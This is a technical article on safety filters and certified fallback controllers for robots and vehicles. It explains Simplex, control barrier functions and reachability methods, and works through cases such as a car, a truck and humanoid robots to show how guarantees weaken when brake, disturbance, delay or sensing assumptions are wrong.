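# How certified fallback controllers fail when the model, the disturbance bounds or the sensor assumptions are wrong

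## What a certified fallback controller guarantees and what it assumes

A certified fallback controller is a trusted program that takes over from an untrusted one, or corrects its commands, so that a machine stays within safe states. The untrusted program is often a neural network trained to drive, fly or walk, and it usually does the task better than any program simple enough to verify. The fallback is less capable, but it has a certificate, which is a mathematical proof or formal approval that it can keep the machine safe.

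A certificate depends on assumptions about the physical world, such as how hard the vehicle can brake, how strong the wind can get and how far off a position reading can be. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the machine. How much safety is lost depends on which assumption failed, by how much, and how much margin the designers left. Nine documented cases, from laboratory robots to an airliner and robotaxis, illustrate the range of these losses.

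The plant is the physical system under control, as distinct from the model of it used in the proof. The performance controller is the untrusted program that does the task, and the fallback controller is the trusted one. A safety filter between the performance controller and the plant checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects it when needed.

### The Simplex architecture

Verifying the performance controller itself would make a fallback unnecessary, but this rarely works for large neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to severe difficulties in scaling formal verification to such networks and in specifying correct behavior. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, add that a network on a moving machine can give wrong outputs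 when its input contains objects absent from its training data, or when an attacker alters that input too slightly for a person to notice. Its outputs also arrive after irregular delays, because the hardware that runs it favors average speed over worst-case speed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues therefore treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and build the protection around it.

The fallback arrangement predates deep learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as the Simplex architecture, intended for factories and defense systems whose owners were afraid to update the software. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and take a majority vote. Under that scheme, an upgrade has no effect until most of the copies have it, and then a single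 bug in it can take the system down. Simplex avoids this problem by allowing two quite different controllers, as long as both respect the same safety limits.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or altering anything, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct however faulty the fast program is. Crenshaw (2008) similarly describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

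Quite the same check isn't possible for a vehicle, because there may be no way to determine whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the monitor accepts the command, even if the command is incorrect. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

Simplex therefore needs a performance controller that runs by default, a fallback controller that can carry out a simple maneuver such as a halt, and a monitor that decides when to switch. The monitor has to switch before the plant leaves the recoverable region, where the fallback controller guarantees recovery and keeps the plant safe from then on. Yang, Islam and colleagues use this term in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Nesti and colleagues tried the arrangement on an inverted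 pendulum and a small rover. They could estimate the recoverable region mathematically for the pendulum. The rover's hazards are harder to put into equations, so they used a safety envelope instead, which is a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. Aerospace engineers call the same family of methods run time assurance, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues do in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

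A fallback controller is sometimes trusted without a proof. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The secondary controller was chosen because it was simple, mature and well understood. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary one is stable.

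The word "certified" has two meanings. A mathematical certificate is a theorem that a model of the plant, under stated assumptions, never leaves a given set of states. A regulator's certification is an official approval, given after a review of evidence such as requirements, tests and the development process. Sha gives the example of an autopilot certified to Level A of DO-178B, the most demanding level of an aviation software standard. The guidance system that sends it steering commands is too complex to pass above Level C, yet the flight control system as a whole has to meet Level A. This kind of approval concerns whether the software meets its requirements, not whether those requirements rest on correct assumptions about the sensors and the air. Laboratory systems often have a theorem but no approval, and a product in service may have been approved without a theorem. The nine cases include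 both kinds of certified fallback, and one fallback with neither a theorem nor an approval.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

Unsafe commands rarely cause harm immediately. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but may already be in a state from which no steering can keep it there. A filter that acted only when the car reached the edge of the road would be too late. Designers therefore use a smaller region called the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe forever if the assumptions hold.

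The guarantee relies on forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it from then on. If the set contains no forbidden state, a plant that starts inside can never reach one. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the largest set that any controller could keep invariant for a model car on a race track. The set shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

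Nobody can check every possible trajectory, so the proof uses a function h(x) that is non-negative when the state x is inside the safe set and negative when it is outside. A theorem Nagumo published in 1942 shows that invariance depends only on a condition at the boundary, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there. Wherever h = 0, the controller must make dh/dt ≥ 0, so that the state moves along the boundary or back inward.

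A control barrier function, or CBF, extends this condition from the boundary to the interior. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function h for which, in every state, some available action achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h is large, and the condition permits a fast approach to the boundary. Closer in, the permitted rate shrinks, and at h = 0 it reaches zero, which is Nagumo's condition again. With the simplest choice, α(h) = kh for a constant k, the value of h can decay no faster than an exponential and so never crosses zero. Older definitions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would have forbidden a car ever to use up any of the margin it started with.

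The filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step. Among the actions u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), it picks the one that minimizes ‖u − u_proposed‖², the squared distance from the action the performance controller proposed. A proposed action that already satisfies the inequality passes unchanged. If the action enters the model linearly, as it does for many vehicles and robots, the problem is a quadratic program that a small computer can solve in real time.

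Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, with brakes that its designers assume can slow it by up to 8 m/s². It needs v²/16 meters to stop, so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/16,

the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at b m/s², then dh/dt = −v + vb/8. With k = 1 per second the condition becomes b ≥ 8(1 − h/v). A car still doing 20 m/s at 45 m from the obstacle has h = 20, and the filter requires no braking yet. At 35 m it would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m, where h = 0, at the full 8. If the driver or the neural network is already braking harder than that, the filter does nothing.

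### Predictive filters, reachability filters and shields

A predictive filter stores a safe plan. At each step it searches for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed action, or one as close to it as possible, and ends in a set of states where the plant can certainly stay safe, such as standstill. The plant carries out only the first action. The rest of the plan remains valid as a backup, which extends the safety proof to the next step.

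A reachability filter uses values computed in advance, usually over a grid of states. The value at each state is the distance from the forbidden region that the best possible control could maintain, starting from that state. The filter switches to that control when the value falls to zero. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the calculation includes disturbances, it models them as the controller's opponent in a game.

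A finite-state shield is a safety filter computed from a model with finitely many states, such as the cells of a map. For each state, it lists the actions after which the system can still be kept safe, and it blocks all others. If the model includes probabilities, the list depends on them, and robust shields allow for a range of probability values.

Wabersich and colleagues compared several of these designs on one simulated inverted pendulum, with a performance controller that pushed at full torque first one way and then the other for six seconds. A basic switching filter kept the pendulum within its limits but made the motor command chatter, and its safe set covered only a small part of the permitted states. The reachability filter had a much larger safe set, which took about a minute to compute on a laptop. The CBF filter gave smooth commands but had a smaller safe set. Of the practical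 designs, a predictive filter that looked 20 steps ahead interfered least, and one that looked only 2 steps ahead interfered most. The pendulum's equations were known throughout, so the comparison covered smoothness and the freedom left to the performance controller, but not the effect of errors in the equations.

### The premises

The guarantee is a conditional. If the plant starts in the safe set, it stays there for ever, whatever the performance controller proposes, provided that:

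- the plant moves as the model predicts;
- the actuators can deliver the actions that the fallback needs, and deliver them on time;
- disturbances stay within the disturbance bound, the largest unmodeled force or error that the certificate allows for;
- the filter receives the true state of the plant, or an estimate with a correct error bound;
- the filter's problem has a solution at every step, and the computer finds it before the deadline.

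Model mismatch, any difference between the plant and the model used to certify the controller, is hard to avoid even in mass production. Wabersich and colleagues note that two cars of the same type can be described by the same equations but have different parameters because of manufacturing tolerances, wear or replacement parts. Measuring each car is expensive, and a single design that accounts for the variation between cars is conservative for all of them.

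Actuator limits cause a more basic problem. The standard CBF filter, as Ames and colleagues write it, places no limit on the action, so a mathematical solution nearly always exists. Real brakes and motors have limits, and even with a function that correctly describes an obstacle's shape, the plant may reach states where no permitted action satisfies the inequality. The car's h avoids this because it includes the 8 m/s², so the whole safe set depends on that one number.

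Timing is easy to leave out of the mathematics. Sha and colleagues included it in 1995 by assuming that Simplex used a scheduling method that guarantees deadlines as long as processor load stays below a threshold. Nesti and colleagues warn that designers must measure the full delay between their system's two computing domains, since it can destabilize the plant. But in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) find that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory.

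A robust filter is designed for the worst case within a fixed set of errors, so it does not need an exact model. It relies instead on a disturbance bound, and its guarantee holds only while the disturbance stays within that bound. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026), a filter of this type handled a smooth disturbance on a nonlinear system without retuning. A harsher test of the actuators took the system outside the certified set of errors, where the problem the filter solves no longer had a solution.

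The assumption about measurement often goes unstated. Wabersich and colleagues explicitly assume direct and continuous access to the state, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) lists the same access and a correct model as conditions for the guarantees of CBF filters. A real machine estimates its state from cameras, wheel sensors or satellites. Measurement-robust filters add a margin for the estimation error, so they depend on a bound on that error.

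If a disturbance pushes the plant to a state where the filter's problem has no solution, the software still has to output something. Predictive filters often soften the constraints, allowing slight violations at a heavy penalty. The computer can then always find an action, but Wabersich and colleagues caution that the violation may not shrink back to zero afterwards.

CBF filters tolerate some noise and modeling error. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the inequality requires h to rise, and Ames and colleagues show that the filter then drives a state that has been pushed out back toward the set. Input-to-state safety, a later refinement, bounds how far out the state can go. Returning to the set helps a robot that has drifted over a painted line, but is much less useful when the boundary is a wall. It also requires actuators with enough strength left to reverse the plant's motion.

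Several assumptions can also fail together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a fault in shared power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable both the learned controller and its safeguard. It recommends assumption monitors, which check during operation that the certificate's assumptions still fit the sensor data. They check whether readings are fresh, how far the plant's motion departs from the model's prediction, and whether the corrective action is feasible. Zheng and colleagues want each component to have a written contract that lists its assumptions about sensor quality, delays and surroundings, so that the component can report a degraded status when an assumption fails.

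### A car with weaker brakes than its model

Suppose the car from before uses a plain switching fallback. At 20 m/s, with assumed braking of 8 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. The performance controller drives until the obstacle is 25 m away. The monitor then switches to the fallback, which brakes fully, and in the model the car stops exactly at the obstacle.

If the road is slippery and the actual braking limit is 5 m/s², braking over 25 m reduces v² from 400 to 400 − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so the car hits the obstacle at √150, or about 12.2 m/s. If the brakes also take 0.3 s to respond, the car first travels 6 m at its original speed. It then has only 19 m to brake and hits the obstacle at √210, or about 14.5 m/s.

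| Real plant | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed if the fallback triggers at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s², no delay (as assumed) | 25 m | 0 |
| 8 m/s², 0.3 s delay | 31 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 5 m/s², no delay | 40 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 5 m/s², 0.3 s delay | 46 m | 14.5 m/s |

In the two rows with weak brakes, the fallback brakes as hard as the car can from the moment it takes over, and no better braking program would have avoided the crash. The fallback takes over too late because the monitor still computes h = 0 at 25 m, when the car has already left the true safe set. At that point full braking on the real road gives dh/dt = −20 + 20 × 5/8 = −7.5 m/s, but the certificate requires at least zero.

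Even small errors can cause a collision. If the real braking is only 1% below the assumed value, the car needs an extra 25 cm to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. With a 10% shortfall, it hits at 6.3 m/s. Engineers hope for graceful degradation, where the loss of safety grows gradually with the size of the error. Here the extra stopping distance does grow gradually, but the impact speed rises steeply from the first percent.

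A trigger at 46 m would have covered both errors. Making the filter intervene earlier or harder to cover errors in the model or the measurements is called margin inflation. On a dry road with prompt brakes, the same trigger would stop the car 21 m short of the obstacle, and in dense traffic it would activate constantly. Too much caution about the fallback can prevent the system from completing its task even when the model is exact. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a hallway with a moving obstacle and a side pocket to hide in. Two filters that approved an action only if the robot could retreat to the pocket at once, or almost at once, left the performance controller in control for 28.8% and 55.3% of the steps, and the robot never reached its goal. A third filter, which also considered retreating later, left it in control for 87.5% of the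 steps, and the robot reached its goal.

Gradual intervention provides some of the margin with fewer drawbacks. The CBF filter with k = 1 starts to brake at 45 m instead of 25 m. On the slippery road, without the delay and with brakes that deliver any commanded deceleration up to 5 m/s², the car would still hit the obstacle, but at about 6 m/s instead of 12 m/s.

The other remedy is to detect the brake fault before an emergency. An adaptive filter updates its model or its error set from data while it operates, and an assumption monitor could at least raise an alarm, but both need data that reveal the fault. On this road, every gentle stop goes exactly as the model predicts, because the car can still brake at 3 or 4 m/s² on command. The missing 3 m/s² shows only in an emergency. *Physical AI* makes the general point that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. The 0.3 s delay is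 easier to detect because it appears every time the car brakes.

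## A heavy truck whose brakes respond late

The brake delay in the car example was hypothetical, but Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) describe a real one in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. They put a CBF filter on an International ProStar+, a class-8 tractor (the heaviest class of American road vehicle), and had it follow a vehicle that braked hard. The tractor pulled no trailer. Researchers had proposed CBFs for cars from the beginning, but no one had yet tried a CBF filter on a full-scale road vehicle.

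The model behind the filter has three quantities: the bumper-to-bumper distance D, the truck's speed v and the leader's speed v_L. The distance changes at the rate v_L − v, and the truck's acceleration equals the commanded acceleration u:

dD/dt = v_L − v,  dv/dt = u.

The model does not include the engine or the brakes. A fixed conversion turns the commanded acceleration into a torque, and in the model the truck delivers this acceleration at once. The model also leaves out air drag and rolling resistance, which is harmless because both slow the truck down. Leaving out the response time of the brakes is not harmless, because the real truck starts braking later than the model predicts.

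The barrier function is h = D − ρ(v, v_L), where ρ is the minimum safe distance, a quadratic function of the two speeds. With the coefficients that Alan and colleagues chose, ρ is 21.5 m when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s (58 km/h), 27.3 m when the leader has stopped and the truck is travelling at 16 m/s, and 2 m when both stand still. The performance controller was a hand-designed cruise controller with a target following distance of 25 m. It received the leader's position, speed and acceleration by radio.

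In simulation, the leader braked hard from 16 m/s. Without the filter, the cruise controller avoided a crash but let the truck get closer to the leader than ρ allows. Adding the filter kept h from becoming negative. On the real truck, h became negative in run after run, both with and without the filter.

To make the runs comparable, the team recorded one hard stop by a human driver and streamed the recording to the truck as if it came from the vehicle ahead. A real vehicle imitated the recorded motion, but only for visualization. The team scored safety by computing h from the recording, so a negative h means that the truck came closer than ρ to the recorded leader, not that it collided.

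A plot of commanded against actual acceleration showed that the truck responded to commands late. During the stop, the two accelerations differed by up to about 4 m/s². When the team added this recorded difference to the simulation, the simulated truck failed in the same way as the real one, which is good evidence that the lag caused the failure.

### Input-to-state safety

Alan and colleagues kept the simple model rather than modeling the brakes in detail. They treated the whole difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance d(t), so that dv/dt = u + d(t). They assumed that its size never exceeds a bound δ, which they set at 4.5 m/s², slightly above the largest difference they had measured.

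Input-to-state safety describes how far such a disturbance can push the plant out of its safe set. The rate dh/dt has a part that does not depend on the command, written L_f h, and a part L_g h · u that does. The factor L_g h is the change in dh/dt for each unit of acceleration. It is negative for the truck, since speeding up uses margin, and equals −1.58 s when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s. The disturbance adds a term L_g h · d, which at worst lowers dh/dt by |L_g h|δ. The plain filter ignores this term. The robust one compensates for it by tightening its condition:

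L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α_c h + (L_g h)²/ε₀.

Here α_c is the constant called k in the car example, 0.1 per second for the truck, and ε₀ is a positive number that the designer chooses. On the real truck the condition gives

dh/dt ≥ −α_c h + (L_g h)²/ε₀ − |L_g h|δ.

The last two terms form a quadratic in |L_g h|. Its lowest value is −ε₀δ²/4, which it takes at |L_g h| = ε₀δ/2. So whatever L_g h happens to be,

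dh/dt ≥ −α_c h − ε₀δ²/4.

The right-hand side is zero at

h* = −ε₀δ²/(4α_c)

and positive for any lower h, so a truck that starts above h* can never fall below it. The filter no longer guarantees h ≥ 0. It guarantees that the truck stays in a larger set, h ≥ h*, and doubling the disturbance bound makes the permitted shortfall four times as large.

For ε₀ = 0.8, the formula gives h* = −0.8 × 4.5²/(4 × 0.1) = −40.5 m. At 16 m/s behind a stopped leader, the safe distance is only 27.3 m, so this guarantee does not rule out a collision. In the experiment, the lowest value of h was +22.09 m.

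The bound is so pessimistic because it allows the disturbance to act at full strength indefinitely. With α_c = 0.1 per second, h would take tens of seconds to settle near −40.5 m, but a hard stop from 16 m/s takes only a few seconds. For larger ε₀, the formula also assumes impossible values of L_g h. At ε₀ = 4, the worst case occurs at |L_g h| = 9 s, but |L_g h| never exceeds 2.3 s in the experiment's speed range.

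A smaller ε₀ gives a larger margin because ε₀ is in the denominator of the added term. In the command, the filter adds L_g h/ε₀ to the acceleration that the plain filter would allow. At 16 m/s, this is 2 m/s² of extra braking for ε₀ = 0.8 and 0.4 m/s² for ε₀ = 4.

The extra braking lengthens the following distance even when nothing is wrong. Behind a leader at a steady 16 m/s, the truck can hold its speed only if α_c h ≥ (L_g h)²/ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.8, this requires h to be about 31 m and the following distance about 53 m, which is 28 m more than the cruise controller's target. The measured excess was 25.4 m.

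### What the margin cost on the road

A constant ε₀ applies the same correction whether the truck is dangerously close or far behind. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example that has two state variables. A periodic disturbance still pushed the system out of its safe set when ε₀ was 1. Reducing ε₀ to 0.1 kept the system inside, but the filter drove it far from the boundary and degraded its performance.

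To solve this, they let ε depend on h and proved that a similar guarantee still holds as long as ε never decreases when h increases. For the truck they used ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), which is small near the boundary and outside it, where the truck needs a strong correction, and large well inside it. Setting λ = 0 makes ε constant again. They tested nine pairs of ε₀ and λ on the truck, with three runs for each.

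| Extra following distance (m) | ε₀ | λ | Measured lowest h (m) | Guaranteed lowest h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.43 | 0.8 | 0 | 22.09 | −40.5 |
| 6.19 | 3 | 0 | 2.99 | −151.9 |
| 4.70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −4.4 |
| 4.69 | 4 | 0 | 1.02 | −202.5 |
| 4.34 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | −7.0 |
| 3.54 | 5 | 0 | −0.45 | −253.1 |
| 3.07 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.86 | −7.6 |
| 2.22 | 0.8 | 0.35 | −1.03 | −5.6 |
| 2.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.27 | −3.8 |

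Five pairs kept h positive and four did not. Every pair that added at least 4.3 m of following distance passed, and every pair that added 3.5 m or less failed. The failures were mild. Since ρ is never below 2 m in this speed range, a shortfall of 1.27 m still leaves at least 73 cm between the truck and the recorded leader.

Making ε depend on h improved the theorem's guarantee much more than it changed the driving. The pair (0.8, 0.25) behaved almost exactly like the constant ε₀ = 4 and reduced the following distance by only 35 cm, but it raised the guaranteed lowest h from −202.5 m to −7 m. Even the best guarantee in the table allows h to fall to −3.8 m, a violation larger than the 2 m gap at standstill, so the theorem alone does not rule out a collision at walking pace.

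The guarantee is also a poor guide to which setting will work best. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the worst measured result. Its large λ makes ε grow quickly inside the safe set, so the correction is weak when the leader starts to brake. The guarantee depends only on ε at h*, outside the safe set, where the same large λ makes the correction strong.

A similar threshold in ε appeared on a humanoid robot. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, filtered the joint velocities of TOCABI, which is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. They treated the difference between the commanded and achieved joint velocities as the disturbance. In simulation, they made every part of the robot 20% heavier than in the controller's model and commanded the hands along circles that would cut through the torso. With a plain CBF filter, about half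 of the collisions remained, whatever α they chose. With the added term and ε = 10, there were no collisions for α up to 30 per second. Above that, the commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned.

The real robot weighed 102 kg, against 96 kg in the model. An operator steered its hand toward a box on a table. With ε = 30, h stayed non-negative in all four attempts. With ε = 50 it became negative in all three, and the spheres that stood for the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. (The sphere around the box was larger than the box, so overlap does not necessarily mean contact.)

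Lee and colleagues followed a rule of thumb from earlier work: start with small α and ε and raise them until the robot performs well enough. They did not measure a disturbance bound first. This approach is practical, but only the motions tried during tuning support the resulting margin.

### Sampling and delay

The truck's lag arose between the command and the wheels, but a filter can also introduce timing errors. The CBF condition is stated in continuous time, whereas a computer solves the filter's problem at one instant and holds the resulting command until the next step. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that the certificate covers only the first instant of each step. The car from the previous section, at 20 m/s, covers 40 cm during one 20 ms step.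 If its plain switching fallback triggers one step late, the car hits the obstacle at 2.5 m/s.

Fast sampling reduces this error but does not always remove it. Brunke and colleagues studied states where L_g h is zero or nearly zero. There, the command has no immediate effect on h, so the CBF condition accepts any command, and the performance controller's command is applied unchanged for a full step. In their simulation, the filter ran every millisecond, but the plant still drifted into this region, the command jumped back and forth between −3.20 and 2.04, and the state left the safe set.

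They saw the same behavior on a 33-gram quadrotor with a filter meant to keep it from hitting the floor. The sampling interval was 0.167 s. Near L_g h = 0, the thrust correction swung rapidly between −14% and +37% of the quadrotor's weight, and the quadrotor left its safe set.

Three changes to the filter helped:

- An extra penalty pulled the command toward a safe backup controller wherever L_g h was small. The swings shrank to at most 2% of the weight, and the quadrotor stayed inside the set.
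- Rotating the safe set moved the problematic states to a place where the performance controller was harmless. The swings and the violations both disappeared.
- A smaller set with straight edges had no such states at all. The quadrotor briefly left this smaller set but not the original one, at the price of a large part of the permitted states.

The margin used on the truck would not have solved this problem, because its added term is proportional to (L_g h)² and vanishes in these states. The truck itself did not face the problem, since its |L_g h| is at least 0.5 s over the whole speed range.

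A more thorough remedy, given in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020), is to require the condition to hold for every state that the plant could reach within one sampling interval under any permitted input. The guarantee then covers the time between samples as well, but the filter is more conservative. Close to the boundary there may be no command that satisfies the stricter condition, in which case a backup controller has to take over.

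A filter can similarly either protect against every delay up to some maximum, which reduces performance, or use the actual delay. Singletary and colleagues favor the second, since engineers can usually measure a particular machine's delay fairly easily. If the delay is known, the filter can check the state that the machine will have reached when the command takes effect. But the certificate then also assumes that the measured delay is correct. The truck's lag came from complicated dynamics in the drivetrain and brakes, and one fixed number would have captured only part of it. The filter would still need some margin for the rest, unless it estimated the lag while driving, as adaptive filters do for other parameters.

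In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured such a remainder directly. An operator with a virtual-reality headset guided the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid to one of two neighboring safety switches, which carried no current. The filter had to keep the tool at least 50 mm from the other switch. In each of twelve rounds, the operator also deliberately pushed the tool toward the wrong switch. The robot never operated the wrong switch, and it completed ten of the twelve intended operations.

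The arm's commanded position never came closer than 50.00 mm, but its measured position came as close as 49.04 mm. All 20 measurements below 50 mm occurred just as the arm began an automatic retreat. Liu and colleagues suggest that the arm lagged behind its command and kept moving briefly after the command stopped. They conclude that the 50 mm margin must cover this lag as well as model errors.

The overshoot was less than a millimeter, but the lag was sometimes much larger. In two retreats, the arm had already reached 50 mm when the commanded position was still about 61 mm away. The overshoot stayed small because the filter checked the measured position as well as the commanded one. A filter that checked only its own commands would not have detected the difference. Both distances are to a box that the software had fitted to a camera image beforehand, so neither includes the error of that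 fit.

The filter's computer also missed deadlines. Its control loop had a nominal period of 20 ms, but 461 cycles took longer, up to 36.8 ms. The optimization took only about 0.5 ms on average, so it did not cause the delays. When no command passed the checks, the arm held its position, usually for no more than two cycles but once for 61 seconds. In that case, the tool had moved past the edge of the modeled box, where the software could not construct its constraints, and holding still kept it there until the operator manually ordered a retreat. A truck moving at 16 m/s cannot hold its position while it waits for a valid command, as an arm safely can.

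### Choosing the size of the margin

The truck's disturbance bound came from one braking maneuver by one tractor without a trailer. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration depends on how abruptly the command changes, so a more sudden stop could push it above 4.5 m/s². It also depends on the filter, because a different ε produces different commands. A margin chosen from old data may therefore be wrong for the commands that result from using it.

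*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes starting with a large margin and reducing it only when data from the running system justify it. At each step, the filter predicts the next value of h and requires the prediction to satisfy the CBF condition with a margin of c. The barrier loss is the amount by which the actual value of h falls short of the prediction, or zero if there is no shortfall. If the loss is at most c, the real system has satisfied the CBF condition.

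The question is then how often the loss exceeds a proposed smaller margin. For each candidate, the method tests the hypothesis that the probability of exceeding it is at least, say, 10% at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the capital of a gambler who bets that exceedances are rare:

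1. The capital starts at 1.
2. After a step without an exceedance, the method multiplies it by 1.05.
3. After a step with an exceedance, the method multiplies it by 0.55.
4. If the capital reaches 20, the candidate receives a certificate.

If the true probability is 10% or more, these bets lose or break even on average. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1 in 20 chance that the capital ever reaches 20. Without any exceedance, the certificate takes 62 steps, since 1.05⁶² is just over 20. Each exceedance adds about 12 clean steps.

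The 5% limit holds however often the filter checks the result, so it can check after every step and stop as soon as the evidence suffices. The method needs no separate calibration data. It also doesn't require successive steps to be independent, which matters because the filter's choices influence the data. Testing many candidate margins at once does not weaken the guarantee, because a step that stays within a small margin stays within every larger one.

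But a certificate concerns the past. It shows, with the stated confidence, that the risk was below 10% at some moment during the test, and the risk may have risen since. To use the margin now, the method needs two assumptions:

- The designer already knows a maximum margin that always covers the loss and always leaves the filter a permitted command.
- The designer also knows a limit on how fast the risk can rise as the state, the command and the disturbances change.

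The filter uses a certified margin only if the risk cannot have risen too far under the second assumption. Otherwise it returns to the maximum margin. New tests start at regular intervals so that recent certificates are available.

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with random displacements that its model did not include. They ran 200 trials per setting and required the risk of exceeding the margin to stay below 30% at every step. The table compares some of the filters. Quantile tracking, an existing method, adjusts the margin so that it is exceeded at a target rate on average over time.

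| Filter | Average margin, relative to the maximum | Time through the maze | Steps that violated the CBF condition | Runs that exceeded the 30% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% | – |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |
| Maximum margin | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, loose limit on rising risk | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
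| Certified, tight limit on rising risk | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The certified filters kept to the risk limit in every run, and across all settings at most 2.5% of the runs contained a false certificate, well below the permitted share. The robot was about as fast as with quantile tracking when the limit on how fast the risk can rise was tight, but barely faster than with the maximum margin when that limit was loose. The benefit therefore depends mainly on how much the designer knows in advance about the disturbance, which was unknown on the truck.

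A 30% risk of breaking the CBF condition at each step is also a weak guarantee. One violation seldom takes the robot out of the safe set, but the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the set adds up the risk over time. With these settings, the bound reaches 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate. A lower risk limit would strengthen the bound but delay certification.

The truck would be a hard case for this method. Steady cruising would quickly produce enough clean steps to certify a small margin, because the lag hardly matters when commands change slowly. When the leader braked, both the state and the command would move far from the test conditions, and the filter would correctly return to the maximum margin. But the truck would already be following at the shorter distance. The method assumes that a permitted command always exists at the maximum margin, and a truck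 this close might not be able to brake hard enough for one to exist.

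## A quadrotor flying into an unmodeled wind

The truck's disturbance bound came from a measurement of the lag it had to cover, but engineers often have to choose a bound before they know what disturbances the system will meet. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) chose a bound for a small quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) in still air, and then switched on a fan. A learning program controlled the quadrotor's height, and a fallback was supposed to keep it off the floor and the ceiling.

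### Safety as a game against the disturbance

The fallback came from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind the reachability filters introduced earlier. It needs a model of the plant, and Fisac and colleagues used a very simple one:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = k_T u + g + k₀ + d(x).

Here x₁ is the altitude, x₂ the vertical speed, u the thrust command between 0 and 1, and g = −9.8 m/s². The team found the constants k_T and k₀ by running the motors while the quadrotor sat on a scale. The disturbance d(x) covers everything else that affects the vertical motion and can vary with the state. The model omits sideways motion because a separate onboard controller handled it.

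Let l(x) be the distance to the nearer of the floor and the ceiling, negative once the quadrotor has passed either. The method then sets up a game in which the controller picks the thrust to keep the lowest future value of l as high as possible, while the disturbance picks any value within its bound, at every moment, to make that lowest value as low as possible. The value function V(x) is the lowest value of l when both play perfectly from state x, so it measures how close the quadrotor will come to the floor or the ceiling in the worst case. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. A fallback that survives the worst disturbance within the bound also survives real wind, which isn't adversarial, as long as the wind stays within that bound.

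To find V, a computer starts with V = l at every point of a grid of altitudes and speeds. It then works backward in time, lowering V wherever the disturbance could force the quadrotor into a worse state, until the values stop changing.

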